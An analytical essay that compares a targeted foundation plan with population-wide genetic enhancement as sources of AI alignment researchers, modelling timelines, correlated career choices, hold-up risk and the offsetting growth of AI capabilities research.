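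Yudkowsky and Soares don't think either plan can work in an AI race. On their If Anyone Builds It page, they write that making humans smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot run alongside AI development. Even if AI below human level helped produce such people earlier than expected, those people would still have to solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence before the rest of the industry built an unsafe one.

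If they are right, we have to multiply both plans' yields by the chance that governments stop the race. That chance is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but the length of the halt does. If the halt collapsed in 2055, the foundation's children would be only 18 and would not have started work, and the 5-point plan would have supplied less than half a researcher. A halt until 2080 would give either plan's researchers time to start, but Yudkowsky and Soares want them to have years or decades to work after that. An international agreement would have to last half a century or more, through many changes of government and while computers grew cheaper.

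Benson-Tilsen accepts part of the objection. If AI that can take over the world arrives within 15 years, he says, reprogenetics is almost totally useless. But he thinks people are too ready to stop there, and his reply depends on what happens at the margin. Bringing a plan forward from a date s₂ years away to a date s₁ years away saves the world only if the danger would have struck in between. In tsvibt's formula, the benefit is found by taking each possible length t of the plan and multiplying two probabilities:

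benefit = sum over t of P(the plan takes t years) × P(disaster comes between t + s₁ and t + s₂ years from now)

With a yearly risk of 5% and his ten stages of research, having the method in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the chance of disaster by 1.8 percentage points, and having it in 5 instead of 10 lowers it by 2.3. At 3% a year, having it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the chance by 3.1 points. He calls this a lot, and it is a lot for a risk of human extinction. In 2026 he added a case with a 10% yearly risk, in which saving the world in 40 years instead of 50 still lowers the chance of disaster by about one point.

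The same assumptions also give the plan's total chance of success. If the method arrives in ten years, the chance that a solution comes in time is about 61% at a yearly risk of 1%, 8% at 5%, and 0.6% at 10%. tsvibt admits that the model is arguably optimistic, since it gives amplified people a very high chance of solving alignment within 50 years. The model also leaves out whether they choose to work on alignment. If they choose their own careers, each of these figures must be multiplied by the chance that enough of them choose alignment.

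Assuming a constant yearly risk also helps his case. Even at 10% a year, there is a 7% chance that superintelligence has still not arrived after 25 years, and all the benefit of enhancement comes from that 7%. For someone who is nearly certain that it will arrive by 2040, the chance is much smaller and the marginal gains almost vanish. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the end of 2045 as the date for fully automated AI research in its "long timelines" scenario. A child born in 2027 would be 18 by then, so even a date that such forecasters consider late would come before either plan had produced much.

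Much therefore depends on how confident anyone should be about the date. TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, urged people to prepare for worlds in which such AI comes in 20 or 50 years as well as for the next ten. Neither plan would help much in the 20-year case, because the children would still be in school, so the argument rests on the 50-year case. In 2026 Benson-Tilsen still found it unreasonable to put more than 80% on the next 15 years. He thinks current systems owe most of their skill to copying what people have written, and that they lag far behind people in forming new ideas and learning from few examples. His argument is about how the systems work, and people who have watched them improve quickly may well conclude the opposite. But his case for preparing doesn't depend on his being right, because a reader who gives his view even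 a one-in-five chance still puts a good part of her probability on the decades when enhanced people could help.

He also gives little weight to the use of AI in AI research, because he thinks a shortage of programmers never held back the most important research. AI companies already use their own systems for research, and a person who starts work in 2052 would presumably find AI doing many of the tasks that junior researchers do now. If AI systems write the software and run the experiments, people who only just pass the threshold have less to add and should get less weight in the yield formula, while the few who can tell a real solution from a merely plausible one should get more. This favours strong enhancement over a small gain for everyone. If AI systems also learn to judge solutions reliably, neither plan has a yield worth counting, though Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody could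 safely check whether the systems had learned this.

Benson-Tilsen also replies that enhancement could help before the children grow up. If it were visibly on its way, people who want AI in order to cure diseases would have a safer route to the same benefits, which would weaken the case for racing to build AI. A critic in the *New cause area* discussion doubted this, because companies build AI believing it will be cheaper and more capable than any human, and will arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen himself presumes the effect is not very large.

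His comparison with a pause is more useful to a planner. If enhancement is the only long-term solution, he argues, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending a pause in AI development by a year. By that standard, each year cut from the twenty that parents take to adopt a method, or from the ten that scientists need to develop a stronger one, is one year less that diplomats have to make the pause last.

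## Test how far the plan depends on particular people

Two plans with the same yield can have very different chances of success. If one plan produces six alignment researchers half the time and none the other half, and another always produces three, both have a yield of three. Someone who needs at least one researcher should prefer the second plan because it never fails to produce one, but someone who needs six should prefer the first because the second never produces that many.

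### Ten people with a 30% chance each

Suppose a plan enhances ten children, and each has a 30% chance of choosing alignment. The expected number of researchers is three. If the children decide independently, the chance that none chooses alignment is 0.7^10, or just under 3%, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one does. The chance that at least five do is about 15%.

Correlated choices change these figures. Statisticians often model them with the beta-binomial distribution, which assumes that members of a group share an inclination, that this inclination varies between groups, and that each member decides by chance according to it. The correlation ranges from 0, where the children decide independently, to 1, where they all make the same choice.

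With a correlation of 0.5, each child's choice is strong evidence about the others. Before anyone has decided, each child has a 30% chance of choosing alignment. If the first chooses it, the second's chance rises to 65%, and if the first declines, it falls to 15%. After nine refusals, the tenth child's chance is only 3%. The chance that all ten refuse is therefore 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.9 and so on up to 0.97, or about 38%, so the chance that at least one chooses alignment is only 62%. If all ten always decide alike, that chance drops to 30%.

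The table gives the chance of getting a team of at least a certain size. Every column has a yield of three.

| Smallest useful team | Ten children, independent | Ten children, correlation 0.5 | Ten children who all decide alike | 3,000 people at 1 in 1,000, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 62% | 30% | 95% |
| 2 | 85% | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | 62% | 42% | 30% | 58% |
| 4 | 35% | 36% | 30% | 35% |
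| 5 | 15% | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| 7 | 1% | 21% | 30% | 3% |

Correlation does the most harm when one or two people are enough. When the work needs a team of five, correlation doubles the chance of success, because a plan that expects three researchers will produce five only by luck, and correlation makes both unusually high and unusually low numbers more likely. Even so, a planner who needs five researchers and expects three should enhance more children rather than seek correlation.

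The 3,000 people do about as well as ten independent children, and slightly worse if one researcher is enough. So having more people doesn't by itself make a plan safer. A small group is riskier mainly because its members are more likely to influence one another or to be put off the work by the same thing.

The foundation from the earlier examples needs five of its 20 children to choose alignment research. If each has a 25% chance of doing so, the expected number is five, but the foundation gets at least five only 59% of the time if the children decide independently, and 37% of the time if the correlation between their choices is 0.5. To be 90% sure of getting at least five, it would need each child to have a 36% chance if they decide independently, or a 77% chance with that correlation.

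Adding children helps much less when their choices are correlated. If they decide independently and each has a 25% chance of choosing the job, 30 children are enough to give the foundation a 90% chance of getting at least five researchers. If the correlation is 0.5, even 1,000 children would supply five only a little over three-quarters of the time, because in the remaining cases almost nobody with that upbringing wants the job.

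### Why a group might decide alike

Nobody has measured how strongly career choices would be correlated in a group like this, so 0.5 is only an illustration. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that a large early cohort of enhanced people might form a close community. The members could then make the same mistakes, challenge one another less, and crowd into AI research instead of spreading across many fields. Other people might also trust them too much.

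Shared errors would do harm even if all ten children chose alignment, since ten people with the same blind spot are not much better than one at spotting a false solution. tsvibt hopes instead for many people able enough to work out independently that alignment is very hard. He thinks AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from so many people plainly smarter than themselves. But if ten of these people learned the argument at the same school, an AI researcher could fairly reply that their teachers had brought them up to believe it.

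Supporters of strong enhancement can answer that very able people will agree for a better reason. If advanced AI threatens everyone, people that intelligent will see it for themselves, and at least some of them will probably act on it. Their choices would still be correlated, because they would all depend on whether the argument is true. This makes the plan look safer to someone who is sure the argument is right, but someone who gives it a 60% chance should expect a 40% chance that most of the group will examine it and sensibly choose other work.

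Cloning would make the choices even more alike. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) objects to enhancement partly because people vary and a trustworthy person can't be copied the way a well-behaved AI system can, so every enhanced individual is a new risk. The essay says that cloning and very similar upbringings would remove some of this variation, though chance differences in development would probably remain. If one malicious genius could ruin everything, similar people are safer, provided the first one turns out well. But if the work needs at least one willing person, the planner should want the children to differ.

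### What large numbers protect against

The 15-point plan adds 7,700 able people in each birth year. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing alignment, the chance that nobody chooses it is 0.999^7,700, or about 0.05%. The chance that at least five people choose it is 88%. One person's refusal hardly matters, because each of the 7,700 contributes an average of a thousandth of a researcher.

These figures assume that the planner's estimate of the share is correct. If the true share is 1 in 10,000, the chance that nobody comes forward is about 46%, and the chance of getting five researchers falls to about 0.1%. By the law of large numbers, the result in a large group will usually be close to the true share, even if the true share is far from the planner's estimate.

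The career share could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Averaged over the same range of shares used earlier for the average yield, the chance that nobody comes forward is about 7%, more than 100 times the original figure. Accounting for this uncertainty therefore raises both the estimated average yield and the estimated chance of complete failure.

Correlation has the same effect, and in a large population even a tiny amount is important. If n people each have a chance p of choosing alignment and the correlation is r, the variance of the number who do so (the square of its standard deviation) is:

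variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The last factor is 5.5 for ten children with a correlation of 0.5. For 7,700 people, a correlation of 0.001, which is too small to detect in a group of ten, makes it 8.7. The chance that nobody comes forward then rises from 0.05% to more than 11%.

It could come from anything that reaches a whole generation. AI companies might double their salaries, or a scandal at a leading institute might make alignment look disreputable. A long and successful halt to AI development might persuade young people that the danger had passed. Each of these would affect children in every town, whoever their parents were. Enhancing people in several countries partly protects the plan against a change of law or fashion in one of them, but the same news may influence young people everywhere.

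The plan based on today's methods depends on luck as well as on the share of able people who choose alignment research. At a gain of 5 points, it adds 890 able people per birth year. If 1 in 1,000 of them chooses alignment research, there is a 41% chance that a given birth year adds no researchers. Over ten birth years at full uptake, that chance falls to about 0.01%. But if the true share is 1 in 10,000, the chance of adding none in all ten years is again 41%.

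Having later birth years also lets a government correct its plan. If the first few years produce no researchers, it can find out why and pay for better jobs before the next group chooses careers. The foundation has only one group, so it can't apply what it learns to a later one.

### What an irreplaceable person can ask for

If exactly five of the foundation's 20 children choose alignment research, any one of them can stop the plan by leaving. If each child independently has a 25% chance of choosing it, exactly five will do so 20% of the time, which is more than a third of the cases in which the foundation gets a big enough team. The 15-point plan has exactly five researchers in about 12% of the cases in which its first birth year supplies enough. That share falls below 0.2% once the second birth year has started work.

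Economists call this a hold-up problem. One side spends money on something that is worth little unless the other side cooperates, and the other side can then demand better terms. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1991) models it with an entrepreneur who borrows money to buy equipment that needs his skill. In the model, he can quit whenever he likes, and the worst penalty is losing the equipment to the lender. *A Theory of Liquidity and Risk Management* (Bolton, Wang and Yang, 2014) argues that the problem arises because nobody can legally enslave himself to a firm in return for funding.

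In one of Hart and Moore's examples, a project earns 10 in each period, and the equipment is worth nothing without the entrepreneur. He can credibly promise to work for one period for 2 and give the lender the other 8, but not to do this for two periods in a row, because at the start of the second he could threaten to leave and raise his share to 5. Lenders expect this and lend less, so some profitable projects never get funding.

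The foundation is in a weaker position than the lender, who at least has a signed contract and may be able to hire someone else to run the equipment. An enhanced 25-year-old has signed nothing, and the foundation cannot transfer her ability to anybody else. She could ask for a very high salary or insist on choosing the research programme. She could also refuse to work until the laboratory stopped selling its results to an AI company, which might be an excellent use of her bargaining power. If an AI company wanted to hire her, the foundation would have to at least match its offer.

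This argument is theoretical. Hart and Moore assume that everyone knows the future returns for certain, and their entrepreneur bargains only over money. Economists still dispute the textbook case, in which a supplier of car bodies supposedly exploited General Motors' dependence on it in the 1920s. Many people who are hard to replace, such as a small town's only surgeon, never threaten anyone. But a donor who worries about hold-up may still decline to pay for the plan, or pay only if the planners have some way to hold the children to it.

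### The motive to press, mislead and monitor

Planners who depend on someone have a reason to limit her freedom to leave. They might tell her that billions of people will die if she goes. They might hide a rival group's progress so that she keeps thinking nobody else can do the work, or read her messages for early signs of doubt. A kind and frightened director who believes that the world depends on five researchers may find these measures easier to justify than a cynical one would.

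The foundation would have more reason to pressure individuals than a government running the population-wide plan. If pressure doubled one child's chance of choosing alignment from 25% to 50%, the foundation would gain a quarter of a researcher on average. Doubling one person's chance under the population-wide plan would gain only a thousandth of a researcher, too little to justify the effort. But the government would have some reason to use propaganda, because a misleading school curriculum that doubled the share of people choosing alignment would add 7.7 researchers per birth year.

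Enhanced people may be easy to pressure even without threats. Scientific American's *Gene Editing Humans* asks whether children edited for musical or athletic talent would feel even more obliged than other children to fulfil their parents' dreams. In *People who want genius superbabies*, one participant warns that enhancing altruism might make a child easier to exploit. This is awkward for a crack team whose members must be visibly altruistic, because altruism makes them less likely to abuse their position but also less able to resist a director who appeals to their conscience.

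*HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that regimes that force people to accept enhancement might also force them to do AI research. It adds that if enhancement is controversial, enhanced people may be persecuted and may become antisocial or reckless in response.

Pressure may not even work. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* notes that people often recognise what an authority tells them as propaganda and learn the opposite lesson. It also says nobody can reliably read human thoughts, and anyone in a brain scanner knows she is in one. Unusually clever teenagers would probably recognise a slanted curriculum sooner than most people. Since they would all have taken it together, many might reject alignment for the same reason.

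Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a well-designed institution with altruistic members can contain such problems. If Anyone Builds It admits that this might not be easy, but argues that it is far more feasible than controlling an AI whose mind nobody understands, because enhanced humans would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. The comparison with AI is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a small team is as safe as a broad plan, which has less need of such an institution.

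The reply is strongest for adult volunteers. A researcher who joined because she wants to prevent extinction loses as much as anyone if the project fails, so she has little reason to threaten it. Her employer can help by publishing its pay scale, letting an outside body hear complaints and, if it has enough people, training two for every line of work. The reply is weaker for children engineered before birth, because nobody can check in advance whether they will be willing to do the work.

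### Signs that a plan tolerates refusal only in name

Almost every planner will say that the children are free to choose. An evaluator can learn more from the budget, the school's rules and what happens when the first child leaves. Several signs suggest that the freedom exists mainly on paper:

- The planners can't say how many people may refuse before the plan fails, or the number they give assumes that everyone decides independently.
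- Leaving costs something. A student who switches to music loses her scholarship or her flat, for example, or the foundation is the only place that offers the medical check-ups enhanced people need.
- Teachers, recruiters or parents receive a bonus for each child who chooses alignment.
- Staff keep files on the opinions and friendships of named children. An anonymous survey of career plans would be enough to plan the number of posts.
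- The children rarely meet well-informed people who think the danger from AI is exaggerated, or enhanced adults who are happy in other careers.
- Fundraising documents describe eight-year-olds as future alignment researchers.
- Nobody has decided, before the births, what to do if the ablest child wants to leave.

An evaluator should also be suspicious if every child chooses alignment, because unanimity suggests a strong shared influence. If ten children each had a 30% chance of choosing alignment and decided independently, all ten would choose it in only about one in 170,000 groups. If their choices had a correlation of 0.5, all ten would choose it in almost 7% of groups. The influence may be harmless, such as a brilliant teacher, so the evaluator has to talk to the children, preferably without the planners present.

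A population-wide plan should be tested the same way, because it can come to depend on particular people without anyone intending it. If only one researcher in the country is working on a promising idea, her government has the same reason to stop her from quitting as the foundation would. A national register of very able children would be a warning sign, particularly if the security services could read it.

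### Plans that spread the risk

The foundation could avoid some of this dependence by recruiting families who live far apart and have different beliefs, instead of bringing up ten children in one community. If the correlation is 0.5 within a group and zero between groups, the chance of getting at least one researcher is 62% with a single group of ten, 78% with two groups of five, and 93% with five pairs. The real improvement would be smaller, because all the families would still have accepted enhancement from the same foundation.

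Separating children just to improve these odds would treat them badly and might backfire. tsvibt suspects that very able children without peers are drawn to ambitious projects they can pursue alone, including AI, and that having peers would make them more interested in doing science with other people. He calls this quite speculative, but even so it is a reason to get variety by including more kinds of families and to leave the children free to make friends with one another.

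Running both kinds of plan at once also helps. The correlated group of ten has a 38% chance of supplying nobody, and one birth year of the 5-point plan has a 41% chance. If the two results are independent, there is only a 16% chance that both supply nobody, and the national programme gets another try every year. But anything that made alignment unattractive to everyone would hurt both plans, so 16% is optimistic.

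A foundation could spend part of its money on making strong enhancement cheap and legal for other families. If the first children it funds choose other careers, enhanced people from other families can take up alignment research within a few years. The project would be delayed but not ruined, and the foundation would have much less reason to press anyone in the first group to become a researcher. However, it could fund fewer children at the start, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects a halt in AI development to be short.

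The mix can include plans that don't involve children. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends investing in several paths, and Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for reprogenetics presents enhancement as part of a portfolio. Recruiting more of today's able people, or enhancing adults who already work on alignment if a method ever becomes available, would make the mix depend less on any one child.

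Mixed plans are least useful to people who believe that only a mind far beyond von Neumann's can solve alignment. At a threshold of 190, even both plans together would depend on the handful of people who qualified, all of whom might choose other work.

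## Add the effects of everyone who chooses other work

A plan's yield includes only the people who go into alignment. If 1 in 1,000 of the additional able people goes into alignment, the other 999 take other jobs, and some of those people will make AI more powerful. A plan could therefore produce the promised number of alignment researchers every year and still leave the world in more danger.

### The net formula

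To include the people who build AI, subtract the harm they do:

net effect = people × (share in alignment × benefit of each − share in capabilities × harm of each)

Here "people" means the additional people above the ability threshold, and "capabilities" means AI capabilities research. The simplest unit is the good that one alignment researcher does. Each alignment researcher then has a benefit of 1, and if a capabilities researcher does a tenth as much harm as an alignment researcher does good, each capabilities researcher has a harm of 0.1.

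The net effect turns negative when

share in capabilities ÷ share in alignment > benefit of each ÷ harm of each

With a harm of 0.1, a plan makes things worse if more than ten people join capabilities research for every one who joins alignment. This threshold doesn't depend on how many people are enhanced, so enhancing more children under a plan that exceeds it only increases the loss.

### The two workforces

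About 600 people worked on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025, by the count used earlier. Nobody has a comparable count for capabilities research, but a rough one exists for four leading companies. In March 2026, Parmy Olson's Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported on a search of LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. The firm found 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

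Many of the other employees don't do research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that sales and related work made up 31% of Anthropic's open roles and 28% of OpenAI's. If 30% of existing staff at all four companies do such work, subtracting them and the safety staff leaves about 7,300 people, or 20 for each person in safety. Counting lawyers and recruiters among the 7,300 makes this ratio too high, but Glass.ai's generous definition of safety, which includes people who protect the systems from attack or the users from psychosis, makes it too low.

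OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the safety count was too low, but declined to give their own counts. If the true number is twice as high, the ratio falls to about 9 to 1. About 2% of AI articles concern safety, which implies a ratio of 49 to 1. Twenty to one is a reasonable middle figure for today, though it may be quite wrong for the 2050s.

In the table, 1 in 1,000 of the people added by the population-wide plans choose alignment and 20 in 1,000 choose capabilities. One in ten of the foundation's 84 able children choose alignment. In the first targeted row, one child goes into capabilities for every eight in alignment, the same ratio as among the MATS alumni. In the second, three go into capabilities for every one in alignment, because a childhood full of talk about AI has made the whole subject attractive.

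| Plan, one birth year | In alignment | In capabilities | Net effect if harm is 0.01 | If harm is 0.05 | If harm is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, open to all | 0.9 | 18 | 0.7 | 0 | −3.6 |
| 15 points, open to all | 7.7 | 154 | 6.2 | 0 | −31 |
| Targeted, few build AI | 8.4 | 1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Targeted, many build AI | 8.4 | 25 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 2.1 |

The targeted plan does better here even when a third of its able children end up building AI, because so many of the others choose alignment. If the plan's children chose alignment no more often than anyone else, this advantage would disappear. The MATS figures are also an optimistic basis for predicting children's careers, since MATS alumni had already applied to work on safety.

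Worrying about AI doesn't reliably keep people from building it, either. As Mint recounts, Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI partly because they thought Google's purchase of DeepMind put too much power in one company's hands. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2021 to co-found Anthropic as a more safety-focused company. Both companies now compete to build the most capable systems. A child who grows up hearing that the first superintelligence will decide everyone's future may conclude that she should build it herself.

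### What one capabilities researcher costs

Nobody has measured the harm that one capabilities researcher does, but a simple assumption gives a reference point. Suppose that 1% more researchers would speed up both fields by the same percentage, and that a given speed-up matters equally in each. Capabilities has 20 times as many people as alignment, so each of them adds a twentieth as much to their field's speed, and does 0.05 times as much harm as one alignment researcher does good. If enhanced people divide between the fields 20 to 1, as people do now, the net effect is zero, because both fields reach their goals sooner by the same proportion and whichever would have finished first still does.

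Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally may do more harm than good. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen points out that if alignment is on course to lose the race with capabilities, this only brings the loss forward. Building a safe AI would probably also require advances in capabilities, so alignment researchers can't finish their work without them.

A plan makes the race more dangerous if it speeds up capabilities by a larger percentage than alignment, and safer if it does the reverse, so the gap between the two workforces doesn't settle the matter. The growth of computing power is one reason to expect alignment to speed up more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. If computing power drives much of the progress in AI, extra researchers matter less to that progress.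 But a researcher with more computers can also try more ideas, which would make her more valuable.

Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to fear that capabilities research would gain more. He compiled them to try to doubt his own work. He doesn't believe all of them, but says that some give him real pause. He replies to most of them in his essay on why enhancement helps.

### Pay, status and seeing the danger

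The first reason, which has good evidence behind it, is that money and prestige draw able people to the companies building AI. Fortune (2025) described companies scrambling to keep elite AI researchers with "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes". Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, that several well-known economists and philosophers had also just left universities for AI companies. American professors in such fields typically earn $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. Access to the most advanced systems may tempt them even more than money, because outsiders can't see how those systems work.

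Benson-Tilsen adds that more people have gone into building large AI systems even as warnings about the danger have become common. Warnings alone evidently don't deter everyone.

Writing as tsvibt, he replies that abler researchers would understand the warnings better. He argues that most leaders of AI companies don't want to kill everyone, so they would stop if they fully understood that their work would do so. Nobody can see a virus spread, but anyone told that a needle has just been in an HIV-positive patient will pull her arm away, because she understands the danger well enough to feel it. He expects very able people to feel the danger of AI in the same way. He admits that clever people are good at deceiving themselves when their income depends on it, but thinks self-deception gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete.

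There is little evidence for this. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, and that heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. So people inside the industry can become alarmed enough to act. But nobody has shown that more able people are more likely to do so, and executives at the leading companies had for years kept building AI while saying it might end humanity.

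A survey of AI researchers that included a good measure of ability would be a useful test. Until someone runs one, the evidence for the pull of pay and status is stronger than the evidence for the reply.

Recruitment favours the population-wide plan. A company that wants enhanced researchers could easily learn the names of the foundation's 100 children and make each of them an offer. It would have more trouble finding enhanced people across a whole country, because most of them would look like any other bright graduate. However, if very able people do see the danger for themselves, that helps whichever plan uses strong enhancement, since a gain of 5 points is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

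tsvibt's hope that many exceptional people would make the warnings harder to dismiss could come true even if enhancement also sent less able people to AI companies. But it needs a large and varied group, which only a population-wide plan with a strong method could supply. It is conjecture, and a few prominent dissenters might have the same effect.

### Work that many people can share

Benson-Tilsen also expects capabilities research to make better use of extra people. Besides getting quick results from experiments, its researchers can build on one another's work. For example, a new training method may improve dozens of existing systems. Enhanced people would also speed up neighbouring fields, such as computer hardware and neuroscience, whose advances help capabilities research.

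Alignment researchers mostly study systems that don't exist yet. They often discover that an approach can't work, and a newcomer has to understand most of these results before she knows where to look. Benson-Tilsen compares this with P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of arguments can't solve it, so anyone who hasn't learned those proofs is likely to spend years on a hopeless approach. More people can search, but they duplicate one another's work.

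tsvibt replies to this only indirectly. He argues that theory is especially important for problems that allow just one attempt, because nobody can learn from failure. People who want to build a safe AI have to get it right beforehand, even though those who merely want a powerful one can keep trying until something works. That makes extra understanding more valuable in alignment, but it doesn't show that extra people would produce it quickly.

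Both arguments describe alignment as a theoretical problem. Researchers who study existing systems would reject much of that description, because they can run experiments and divide up the work. Nobody has compared how fast the two fields progress as they grow, so this remains conjecture. If it is right, it favours the targeted plan with strong enhancement, because a few outstanding people would duplicate less of each other's work than many moderately able ones.

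Benson-Tilsen's next worry is that alignment will gain mainly from extremely able people, while capabilities research will also gain from somewhat able ones. The shape of the bell curve makes this a weaker objection to a small gain for everyone than it seems, even though most of the people such a gain lifts are only somewhat able. For the country with 3.6 million births, the table gives each plan's additions as a percentage of the people in one birth year who would have passed the threshold anyway.

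| Plan | Above 130 | Above 145 | Above 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points at 10% uptake | 11% | 18% | 29% |
| 15 points at 10% uptake | 60% | 158% | about 415% |
| 100 children averaging 160 | 0.1% | 2% | 44% |

The higher the threshold, the larger the percentage increase in the number of people above it. Suppose capabilities research can use anyone above 130 and alignment only people above 145. The 5-point plan then adds 18% to the pool for alignment and 11% to the pool for capabilities research. If people choose between the fields as they do now, the plan adds 12 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher, instead of 20. With a threshold of 160 for alignment, the plan does net harm only if a 1% increase in researchers speeds up alignment less than 38% as much as it speeds up capabilities.

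That is a real possibility if alignment is as hard to divide as Benson-Tilsen thinks. Alignment would also gain less than the table suggests if the people an IQ-based plan adds lack other traits that alignment research needs, such as patience, or if genetic predictors work less well at the top of the range.

The table does support him when the two plans are compared, though. The foundation's group increases the number of people above 160 by 44% and barely changes the number between 130 and 145. If only exceptional people can help with alignment, the targeted plan supplies them without giving AI companies thousands of able engineers.

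### Laws and majorities

Regulation might fall behind research. Benson-Tilsen thinks laws on AI depend less on brilliant ideas than on patient explanation, negotiation and time for people to absorb frightening news. Most voters and politicians will also be too old to have received any enhancement. If researchers speed up and regulators don't, the researchers may eventually escape control altogether, much as people who share pirated films have largely escaped copyright law.

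He divides capabilities research into two kinds. "Red" research takes ideas that already work and runs them at enormous scale, so it needs data centres that a government can find. "Blue" research looks for new ideas, which a few people can do with ordinary computers. Enhancement would directly speed up blue research more than red, because blue research depends more on difficult ideas.

This distinction matters because both plans assume a long halt to the race. A halt would first close the big training projects, and with them many of the jobs that now attract able people, so the ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers could fall well below 20 to 1. But the remaining capabilities researchers would be doing the work that is hardest to police and gains most from exceptional minds. One strongly enhanced person working on it in secret might do far more harm than an ordinary employee of an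 AI company does today. The harm in the net formula should therefore rise with ability, as the weight for alignment researchers does, so that the foundation assumes the same benefits from enhancement for its alignment researchers and for their classmates who build AI.

Events in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether governments can keep up. Hashim reports that in June the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6, and he calls the result a licensing regime in effect. So a government can act within weeks when it is worried, though this one had no settled standard for deciding what was safe. Benson-Tilsen also fears lobbying by a rich industry. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that investors and an OpenAI co-founder started with more than $100 million to discourage regulation. By October it had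 reported a quarter without new donations, and groups that favour AI safety had become major funders too. None of this involved enhanced people, so it shows only that industry money doesn't always win.

One answer to the fear that regulation will lag is tsvibt's argument that wide access strengthens the majority against a reckless few. This effect is small at realistic levels of uptake. If 10% of children gain 5 points, their generation's average rises by half a point, and if they gain 15 points, it rises by a point and a half. The average for all voters rises by less for several decades. The argument favours the population-wide plan, since a targeted plan does nothing for the majority. Hashim and Irwin describe an electorate that already wants regulation, which suggests that the majority lacks organisation more than intelligence.

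Exceptional people may be hard to regulate. Benson-Tilsen notes that society has learned to persuade, support and supervise people within the normal range of ability. It may be worse at noticing when a far abler person is lying or overconfident, and she may come to trust herself too much after years of being cleverer than everyone around her. Nobody can test this in advance, because no such group exists. If he is right, this is a reason to avoid strong enhancement under either plan and to favour a modest gain spread widely.

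A fight over whether to allow enhancement might also use up the political effort that an AI treaty needs. This is a reason to prefer the targeted plan, because a national programme would provoke a bigger fight than 20 or 100 births. Governments might hurry to build AI if a rival country were enhancing its people and keeping the method to itself. That is a reason to prefer open access, provided it extends across borders.

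### The reversal test

tsvibt also offers a more general argument, while conceding that it isn't a proof. Making many people less intelligent would not reduce the danger from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest one possible, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. This argument applies the reversal test, which comes from a paper of Bostrom's on enhancement. Under the test, anyone who opposes a change in one direction must say whether they would favour a change in the other and, if not, why the present level is exactly right.

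The first step is weak because someone who thinks that clever people are the source of the danger can answer yes. A less intelligent world might have taken another century to invent computers, and Benson-Tilsen himself assumes that every advance in capabilities brings disaster closer. A defender can reply that a less intelligent world would also be worse at noticing the danger and at agreeing to stop. But the argument was meant to settle which effect is larger, and this reply leaves that open.

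*HIA and X-risk part 2* also gives a reason why the present level of intelligence might be special. People have adapted their laws, schools and habits to their current abilities, and a rapid change in either direction could upset those arrangements before anyone could replace them. This objection is weaker for slower changes, such as a population-wide plan that takes 20 years to reach 10% of births. The reversal test is about the intelligence of humanity, or of many people, so it offers little support for enhancing a hundred people.

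Another objection is that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. One reader called this the strongest argument against enhancement, because researchers can measure IQ but not wisdom, so they have no data they could use to select for wisdom. Benson-Tilsen answers that judgement is itself a difficult mental task that improves with intelligence, at least when people also have good ideas to learn from. That is probably partly true, but he offers no evidence of how large the effect is.

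### Why companies build AI

tsvibt's remaining reply is about motive. If millions of geniuses were already providing cures and material abundance, building superhuman AI would look like an unnecessary gamble. He also expects a richer society to be calmer, with more energy for watching AI companies and better schools for very able children, some of whom he suspects turn to AI after being bullied and bored. He says he has no idea whether that describes 4% of them or 40%.

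At 7,700 a year, the 15-point plan would take about 130 years to add a million people above 145 in its own country. The world already has several million people at that level, and their work hasn't stopped people from wanting to build AI.

The critic mentioned earlier objected that AI developers are driven by the prospect of something cheaper that arrives sooner, rather than by a shortage of clever people. The hiring figures fit this view. Nearly a third of the companies' open roles are sales-related because they are selling a product to other businesses, and a handful of brilliant biologists would not compete with that product. AI companies do lack elite researchers, whom they fight over, but having more of them would help the companies build AI faster.

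Benson-Tilsen answers by distinguishing the developers' motives from the public case for letting them continue. A single company can always say that someone else would build the same thing. That excuse doesn't work against a worldwide ban, so defenders of AI then have to argue that humanity needs it to cure cancer. If enhancement offered another route to the cure, they would lose their best argument. This claim is more plausible because a ban needs the acceptance of voters and politicians, not of companies. But it depends on people believing in benefits that would take decades to appear. In the *New cause area* discussion, he admits he is quite uncertain whether society would give up AI on these grounds, and urges someone to study why people pursue it.

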